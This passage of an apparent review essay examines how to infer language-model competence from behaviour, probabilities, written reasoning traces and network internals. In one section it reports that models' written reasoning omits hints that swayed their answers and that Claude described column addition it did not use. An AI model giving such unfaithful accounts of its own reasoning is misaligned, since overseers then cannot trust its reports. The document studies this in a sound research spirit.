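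The 2024 preprint of their paper used the phrase "ideal conditions" instead of "fair conditions". They explain that fair conditions exclude luck, such as when the right answers happen to be common words. GPT-4 decoded ciphers much better when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but this did not make it more competent at decoding.

The definition is somewhat circular. Conditions are fair if no auxiliary factor gets in the way, and a factor is auxiliary if it isn't part of the competence, so someone still has to decide what the competence includes. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate this decision with arithmetic. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems requires reading as well. A test without that demand measures arithmetic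 more purely, but it isn't necessarily easier.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a competent model can fail:

- **Auxiliary demands.** The extra task may be trivial for people and hard for a model, as Webb's team argued about counting places in a scrambled alphabet.
- **Limits on computation at test time.** The model doesn't get enough processing steps for the task itself, like a student who has to do long division without paper.
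- **Interference between mechanisms.** The model has a procedure that works, but another process overrides its output. A bilingual child may similarly miss a word in one language because the other language's word comes to mind.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrated the limit on computation with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks". The question and the weights stayed the same, and the model wrote out no reasoning. Because this is a single example, it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

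The three explanations suggest different follow-up tests. If the format adds a demand, a format without that demand should help. If the model has too few processing steps, giving it more should help even when the question stays the same. If a familiar story triggers a competing habit, the model should do better on a story that requires the same inference but doesn't resemble the familiar one.

### Strategies unlike ours

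Millière and Rathkopf also accuse some critics of "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution is not general because it differs from the human one, even when the model performs as well as people do. Millière and Rathkopf would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a general method that no school teaches, but not if it only looked up memorized sums.

They see the same assumption in linguists who say models lack syntactic competence because they predict the next word statistically. If competence requires the architecture that these linguists attribute to people, no test result could show that a model is competent.

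They consider the objection that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so human cognition must be the right standard. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but not a requirement.

Critics have a better reply, but it depends on the claim being made about the model. A difference in strategy counts directly against the claim that a model works as people do, and bears less directly on the claim that its ability is general. We trust short arithmetic tests for people because long experience shows that someone who can add a few large numbers can add others. That experience doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar method. An unhuman strategy therefore doesn't prove that the ability is narrow, but it removes a reason to assume that it is general, so the experimenter has to test a wider range of items.

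For example, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) find in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that models solve false-belief tasks partly with a general mechanism that detects when a representation differs from the present state of the world. Such a mechanism could handle an outdated photograph as well as an outdated belief. Someone who thinks that theory of mind requires a system specialized for minds will count this against the models, but there is no reason to do so if the question is whether a model will track beliefs in the next story.

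### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

To test whether a model has learned English grammar, an experimenter can ask it about sentences or read the probabilities it gives them. Hu and Levy compared the two methods. To read the probabilities directly, the experimenter gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is" as the next word. In the other method, the experimenter puts the same words into a question about which word is likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods.

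They tested three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on four tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | A butterfly has four large ____ |
| Choose the more plausible last word | The archer released the *arrow* or the *interview* |
| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child have studied" good English? |
| Choose the better of two sentences | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" |

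Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results except in a few cases on the first two tasks. The models' answers to questions agreed less with those probabilities as the task and the wording moved further from plain word prediction.

The word-prediction results are especially useful because a model's probabilities are its predictions, so we know what it predicts. If its answer to a question about those predictions doesn't match them, the model has failed to report something it computes, whatever it has learned about grammar. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

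Hu and Frank then asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no posttraining. Larger models showed a smaller gap between the demanding and undemanding methods on grammar, word prediction and the Digit Matrices. They also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, and the undemanding methods revealed abilities earlier.

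Guessing may explain part of this pattern. On the Digit Matrices and a set of trick problems, models either had to produce the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the wrong options. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. A model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50" unprompted. Weak models can therefore show a large gap between the two scores without having any hidden ability. On the trick problems, the statistical test did not confirm that the gap shrank as models got larger.

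The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% with either method. Some models scored close to chance when asked which of two sentences was better, but scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. This is much stronger evidence that the models had learned something their answers to the question didn't show.

### A dispute over eighty sentences

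Each side's conclusion in a *PNAS* dispute depended on its choice of method. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences, covering eight grammatical phenomena, were grammatically correct. They repeated each sentence ten times. Of the models' answers, 57.2% were correct and 74.7% were "yes." Eighty people did far better on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition, while the models' did not. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

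In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences differing only in the grammatical feature under test. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability at or near 100% of the time for every phenomenon except nested clauses. People had scored 47.1% on those, which is below chance.

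They also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. The difference in probability within a pair also predicted how readily people accepted a sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 for the two models they report. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns about scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, and using a key that nearly half of native speakers disagree with risks doing this.

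Finally, people had answered by pressing one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave models the exact prompt that people saw, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people by the original answer key. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the three models in the original study, stayed near chance. The answer format therefore doesn't explain those two models' poor results, and the case that they have the ability rests on the probabilities.

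In the title of a published reply, Dentella's team accused their critics of applying different standards to people and models. The accusation has some merit, because people judged one sentence at a time, whereas the probability method always compared two. Hu and Levy had found that even models answering questions did better when they saw both sentences. A fairer comparison would also show people the sentences in pairs.

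The changing answers are easier to explain, because Dentella and colleagues ran the models on default settings, under which a model usually draws its answer at random according to its probabilities. The researchers argued that models should be at least as consistent as people because they don't get tired or distracted, but random draws can make answers vary without either. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence disagreed with the majority, which is about what a model would produce if it gave its preferred answer a probability of a little over 80%. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, though all three were still less consistent on ungrammatical sentences.

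Probabilities may understate competence too. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell good sentences from bad ones. On syntax, the classifiers scored 97%, the models' answers to questions scored 56.1%, and the direct probabilities fell in between. The paper treats the classifiers' score as the best estimate of competence. This is questionable because a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and an ability the model can't use in any format is hard to call a competence.

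### Practice for the people, none for the models

People and models can also face different demands because they receive different preparation. In the sentence "The letters that the clerk who the managers scold types are late", the verb "types" must agree with "clerk", although "managers" is closer. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models at agreement in sentences with nested clauses like this one. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

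When Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The examples probably showed the models what the task was, rather than teaching them grammar they had lacked. A few examples seem unlikely to teach a general rule for nesting from scratch, and the models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the people were tested on. Examples containing only the simplest sentences would be a cleaner test, since the models could not copy the harder pattern from them.

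A model can also fail a test because it avoids committing to an answer. In a faux pas story, someone unknowingly says something hurtful, such as a guest who calls the curtains ugly when the host has just bought them. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, asked GPT-4 whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't say, which counted as an error. When they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference and that its errors came from excessive caution.

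Scoring rules can hide this difference. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked people and models for one-word answers, a format that had favored models in earlier work. But it counted "unclear" and "maybe" as wrong, so a model that hedged got the same score as one that had misunderstood.

### When is an excuse legitimate?

Dentella and colleagues anticipated that someone would blame their results on the task. They wrote that if critics can call any test that works for people unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language abilities becomes unfalsifiable. This objection is serious, because an auxiliary demand makes a failure weaker evidence of a missing ability, and a critic who can invent demands freely can weaken the evidence from every failure. They added that models display a warning when they can't carry out a request,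 and that none had appeared. This argument is weak, since a model that misreads a question will usually just answer it.

An excuse for a failure should therefore meet three conditions:

1. Someone has measured the demand separately, using a task that involves the demand but not the disputed ability.
2. Removing the demand restores performance.
3. The help that removes it does not supply the answer.

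Without the separate measurement, saying that the question confused the model may only restate that it failed. A demand can also be real without explaining the failure, so performance has to recover when the demand is reduced. The third condition is necessary because enough help would let a model pass without the ability being tested. An experimenter can check this condition by including items on which the same help would lead a guessing model to the wrong answer.

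These conditions can test whether a model failed because of how it was tested, and sometimes they rule that explanation out. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance even with two fixed options, so having to answer freely doesn't explain their failure. Nor does a lack of reasoning time explain o3-mini's trouble with belief stories, because its average score did not rise when it reasoned more.

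The excuse holds for most of the 80 sentences. Hu and Levy had used plain word prediction, where grammatical knowledge was not in dispute, to measure the added demand of answering questions about language, although their set of models was partly different. When the models were tested by comparing the probabilities they gave to paired sentences, performance was close to 100% on seven of the eight phenomena. The comparison doesn't give away which sentence is right, since the two differ only in the feature under test. It is still reasonable to claim, then, that the models had learned to distinguish these sentences, even though they could not reliably judge them when asked. That failure still matters to anyone who wants to use such a model as a proofreader.

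Trying many prompt formats can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. A model that guesses on ten two-choice questions has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If an experimenter tries 20 formats and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one format produces such a score is about 67%. Anyone who finds a format that seems to reveal an ability should therefore test that format again on new items.

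### A word that gives away the answer

The excuse is doubtful for some models on the false-belief task. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 192 versions of stories in which someone moves an object from one location to another. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations, because a model may not answer questions in the required format before posttraining. In half of the versions, the main character sees the move and has a true belief. Some versions end by saying that the character "thinks" the object is in a certain place, and others that the character "goes to get" it from there.

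One could naturally see "thinks" as removing a demand, because the model no longer has to connect a belief to an action. The scores below are for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. Its training data is public and did not contain these stories. The score for each type of story covers 48 questions.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average, "goes to get" | Average, "thinks" |
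|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 51% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 52% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 72% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 79% | 67% |

The word "thinks" pushed the 13-billion-parameter model toward naming the old location whether or not the character had seen the move. Its score on true beliefs fell from 90% to 19%, and its average fell too. Someone who looked only at the false-belief results might conclude that the model had a nearly perfect ability that the harder wording concealed.

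Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer a plausible reason. People tend to say that someone "knows" a thing when it is true and "thinks" it when it may not be. A model that has learned this habit can treat "thinks" as a hint that the character is wrong, which is the answer to every false-belief question. The help therefore fails the third condition. The study also has no separate measure of how well these models connect beliefs to actions. The 7-billion-parameter model's average did rise by about 10 points, so the wording may have revealed a little ability, but a gain that small could be partly luck.

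The low score on true beliefs doesn't prove that the larger models can't track beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the association with "thinks" may interfere with whatever belief tracking the models do, and they cite evidence that the verb affects people in similar ways. To support this explanation, researchers would need to find a wording that removes the association and raises scores on both true and false beliefs. Instruction-following posttraining reduced the effect of the wording, but reasoning posttraining strengthened it.

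### Passing without the ability

A good score can also mislead, because a model can do well on a test without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes by cheating, though a model's score can mislead in the same way without any intention to cheat. In the study by Dentella's team, text-davinci-003 accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that contained only those. But it also accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences, because it answered yes 89.1% of the time.

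The faux pas test produced a similar false success. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better than people on the original questions, where the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues then added stories that varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that Llama 2's advantage may have come from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. Without the added stories, Llama 2 would have ranked above a cautious model that could make the inference.

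When a model's success may not reflect the ability being tested, an experimenter can remove whatever may have helped the model and see whether the score falls, much as they would test a proposed excuse for a failure. As with altered stories, the change must not add a new demand.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then fail to apply it. A correct definition would be good evidence that a person could use the scheme, but it is weaker evidence for a model, because the training text contains many definitions to repeat. The failure is also ambiguous, because a model that reads only text has to infer how words sound, and it could get this wrong even if it knows which lines should rhyme. An experimenter could test the model's knowledge of sound by asking whether pairs of words rhyme, then reduce its need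 for that knowledge by supplying a list of rhyming words without saying where in the poem they belong.

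## Checking behavioral conclusions against written reasoning and model internals

The steps that a reasoning model writes out are part of its output, so they are behavioral evidence too, even though they look like a record of how it reached its answer. Konigsberg cites experiments in which a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's suggested answer, changed a model's choice, but its written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

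Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They interrupted a model right after a step, added "The final result is", and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and recorded the probability again. They made this comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two differences in probability.

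Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.16. The model hardly needed this step when the earlier ones were intact, but the step could partly make up for errors in them. The second comparison matters because written reasoning is repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

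Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, the decorative share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on reasoning shortened in this way, and it still solved 88% of the problems. They describe the new reasoning as 66% shorter, but the token counts they report fell from 732 to 488, a reduction of one third.

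In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

The score used by Zhao and colleagues misses steps whose effect comes later, because the model has to answer immediately. A step such as "Let me put the triangle on a grid" makes no particular answer more likely right away, but it may determine the rest of the reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided this problem by letting a model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at two different steps that it would look for an error. The first step didn't change the chance of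 reaching the original answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

On the hardest problems tested, small Qwen3 models almost always wrote at least one step that changed the chance by more than ten percentage points, and they did so less often on easier problems. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model to do this helped a lot with responses that ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones.

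This method has a different weakness. It treats a step as unimportant if the model was going to write it anyway. Anyone working out 47 × 86 on paper will multiply 47 by 6, so having just done it barely changes their chance of finishing correctly, even though the answer depends on it. The same problem affects Du and colleagues' conclusion that larger models and longer reasoning help by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". They base this on the share of responses in which, from the first step onward, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer. That share rose from 24% to 61% when a small model used its reasoning mode. But a model that reliably carries out a long calculation has a high chance of success at the start, before it has solved anything.

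### Labeling the steps

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, studied the content of written reasoning steps. They collected about 192,000 reasoning traces (each the written reasoning for one problem) from 18 models. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backward from the goal. Models used a wide range of elements on well-defined problems but a narrower range on open-ended ones, where a wide range was more strongly associated with success.

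Kargupta and colleagues found it surprising that logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces but had an association with success of only 0.091. Fitting a problem to the knowledge of its field appeared in 20% of traces and scored 0.234. They suggest that models attempt coherence but carry it out badly. The measure itself may explain the difference, because it is the logarithm of how much more common an element is in successful traces than in all traces. An element found in 91% of all traces can be at most 1 ÷ 0.91, or 1.10, times as common in successful ones. The logarithm of 1.10 is about 0.09 or 0.14, depending on the base, so coherence may have scored close to the maximum. For an element found in 20% of traces, the maximum is at least 1.6.

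Labels also don't show whether a step had any effect. The two error checks in the geometry problem would presumably get the same label, though only one mattered. In the same study, Kargupta and colleagues got better evidence by prompting models to follow the structure of successful traces, which improved performance on complex problems by up to 66.7%. They conclude that the models had abilities they weren't using spontaneously, but the prompt may also have given some models a method they would not have found.

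A trace is therefore most useful when an experimenter can change it. If changing a number in a step changes the answer to match, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step or found the same information elsewhere. Sometimes the trace's content hardly matters. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes one study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning, and another in which replacing correct traces with irrelevant ones didn't harm performance on a formal task. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest models. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could edit the steps behind Claude's answer about Adu's flower to find out whether Claude was following a template.

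### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter check, because researchers can work out most of the computation. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

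A tester who saw only the answers would have correctly concluded that the network first memorized the sums and later learned a general method, but would have dated the change too late. The general method had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked, but the memorized sums were still interfering with it.

Nanda's team found that the network added by rotating points on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that similar networks sometimes use another, which they called Pizza. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. With twelve numbers spaced 30 degrees apart, 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

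The Clock algorithm adds the angles by combining the coordinates with formulas from trigonometry:

- horizontal: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- vertical: (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1, which is the answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the line through the center at 15°, so the network can identify the answer by which line the midpoint is on. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices.

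The Clock algorithm has to multiply the inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that combines information from different tokens. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, and Zhong and colleagues found it in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant.

The algorithms also differ in the score they give to the correct answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the score shrinks as the midpoint gets closer to the center:

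| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite. The networks combined several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

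Both kinds of network learned to add correctly, so they give the same answers, but their scores differ. As predicted, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. A network's output probabilities come from these scores, so an experimenter could in principle detect the difference from outside. But they would be unlikely to think of looking for it without already having the formula for one of the algorithms.

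Later researchers dispute how different the two algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both map a pair of points on circles to a single point on a circle, but through different intermediate stages. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same abstract procedure in both despite low-level differences. If so, someone who inferred from the answers that all these networks add in the same way was right about the general procedure but wrong about its details.

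### Adding 36 and 59

Large language models add ordinary numbers less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic to neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input or result within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them together account for most of the models' accuracy.

Anthropic's researchers found something similar in a version of Claude 3.5, as they reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, one process placed the sum of 36 and 59 at around 92, while others determined that it must end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding columns and carrying. They suggested that Claude had learned to explain addition from people's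 written explanations, separately from learning to add.

Someone who tested the model on thousands of sums would be right to conclude that it hadn't stored each answer, but wrong to infer that it used column addition. Claude's explanation would have made that mistake more convincing. But Claude gave the explanation after the answer, so it could not have helped Claude reach that answer. A reasoning model that writes out the columns before answering can use them to work out the sum.

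Errors could have revealed the difference without any inspection of the model's internals. A poor estimate of the sum's size would turn 95 into 85 or 105. Forgetting to carry also gives 85, but this mistake occurs only in sums with a carry. If a model answered 76 or 96 to 32 + 54, which has no carry, a poor size estimate would be a more likely cause. A model that rarely makes such errors would provide little evidence of this kind.

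This case is hard to classify as either general reasoning or shallow heuristics. Each neuron implements a crude rule that would be useless alone, but together they work on sums the model was not trained on. Further tests, for example with longer numbers, are needed to show how far this ability extends.

### Analogy and belief

Behavioral studies had not settled whether models solve analogies by an abstract procedure. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues, including Taylor Webb from the letter-string dispute, looked for such a procedure inside the models. They used patterns of arbitrary tokens in which, for example, the third item always repeats the first. They found three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads (small units within the attention component). The first stage converts the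 tokens into abstract variables, much like the letters in "ABA". The second works out which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the token that the variable stands for.

This supports what Webb's team concluded from GPT-3's answers, that a language model can solve such problems with something more abstract than stored examples. But the evidence comes from other models, and it is easier to notice that two items are the same than that *m* comes two places after *v* in a scrambled alphabet. A model could have an abstract mechanism for simple patterns and still fail as GPT-4 did on Hodel and West's problems.

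*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model handles stories in which two characters each put a drink into a different container. The model tags each character, container and drink by its order in the story and stores the tags together. When asked what a character believes, it uses the tags to look back to the right drink. If the story says one character could watch the other, the model uses a further tag for that relation to update the first one's beliefs with what the second one did. When the researchers swapped the tags inside the network, the answers changed as this account predicts.

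People who took passes on false-belief stories as evidence of belief tracking were partly right, at least for this model, because a rule like "name the first location" would not need a tag for who can see whom. But these stories state outright whether a character can see the other's actions, so the mechanism can work without inferring what someone sees through a transparent container, as GPT-4 often failed to do. Skeptics who pointed to those failures were also right that passing the standard story did not show that a model can work out what people perceive.

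### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz conclude from research of this kind that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some implement general principles, and others are memorized answers or shortcuts. Many work on the same problem in parallel. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

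Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It made legal moves even in games that began with an opening its developers had left out of the training data. This suggested that it was tracking the board, and researchers confirmed it by finding a record of the board inside the network. When they changed the record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the changed board. Researchers later found many local rules in the same model, including some that favor edge squares late in the game. Near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board.

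Researchers who studied syllogisms found a circuit (a small part of the network that carries out a particular task) that processed logical form correctly, but mechanisms sensitive to content often overpowered it. This could explain the content effects seen in behavioral tests. In another study, Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a network that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

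Beckmann and Queloz argue that because of this mixture, we can't tell from even broad success whether a model is relying on a unifying principle or many shortcuts. The Claude example supports them, since either could produce correct sums. But their argument is about success, and patterns of failure can reveal a mixture without a look inside the model, as Prabhakar and colleagues showed with GPT-4's deciphering.

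### Does looking inside settle the question?

Konigsberg's point about benchmarks is part of a broader argument that behavioral evaluation cannot, even in principle, answer questions about process. He defines *M*(*o*) as the set of mechanisms that could have produced an output *o*. An evaluator sees *o* but not which of those mechanisms produced it. He compares current AI evaluation to psychology before the 1950s, when behaviorists refused to discuss internal processes.

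This argument is sound for a single output. Over many inputs, though, a mechanism must belong to all of the sets *M*(*o*₁), *M*(*o*₂) and so on, so each new item can rule out some candidates. Moore's theorem shows that some candidates will always remain, but they may no longer include anything like recall. Konigsberg recommends ruling out candidates this way. He counts altered inputs, transfer to new domains and patterns of error as evidence about process, and cites the finding that adding an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems lowers models' scores by more than 20 percentage points. All of these tests use only inputs and outputs. His objection is therefore really to benchmark scores, and much of his disagreement with defenders of behavioral testing is about what to call "behavioral".

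*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) starts with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. It discusses probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. If a probe can classify sentences as true or false from this activity, some researchers infer that the network represents truth, and perhaps that it has beliefs.

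Their main objection uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide action and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe could detect either. But acceptance changes with the context and the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so finding out which one a system has requires observing it in many situations.

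The objection is strong for beliefs and desires, since philosophers define these states partly by what they lead someone to do in different circumstances. It applies less directly to questions such as whether a network uses the Clock algorithm, but researchers rely on behavior there too. To find a circuit, they choose a task and inputs for it, then look for the smallest part of the network that preserves the network's outputs on those inputs. The result covers only that task, so a circuit found using stories in which someone leaves the room may play no part when the network processes stories with a glass box.

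Internal measures can also disagree with one another. Language models had long been better at grammar than at reasoning or recalling facts, so some researchers asked whether they handle grammar with separate mechanisms, as the human brain seems to. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar-like tasks shared few components with circuits for reasoning and facts, as the hypothesis predicts. But the grammar circuits also shared few components with each other, which doesn't fit a single grammar system. A second measure tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, and circuits did better on tasks from their own group. The internal evidence thus partly supports the behavioral contrast, depending on how similarity between circuits is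 measured.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behavior has only one explanation by the usual standards of interpretability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough to check every candidate on simple logical functions. "Exactly one of *a* and *b* is true" is a function of this kind, and there are at least two ways to compute it:

- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
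- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

The two formulas are weakly equivalent, so no input can separate them. Their intermediate values differ, so looking inside the model should help, but it may not settle which formula the model uses. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that incompatible algorithms could pass the standard test of matching a network's internal states.

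These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large language model. But researchers can still test whether an explanation makes correct predictions beyond the data they used to find it. For example, a network that uses the Pizza algorithm with only one circle should fail on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on that circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs at particular distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.
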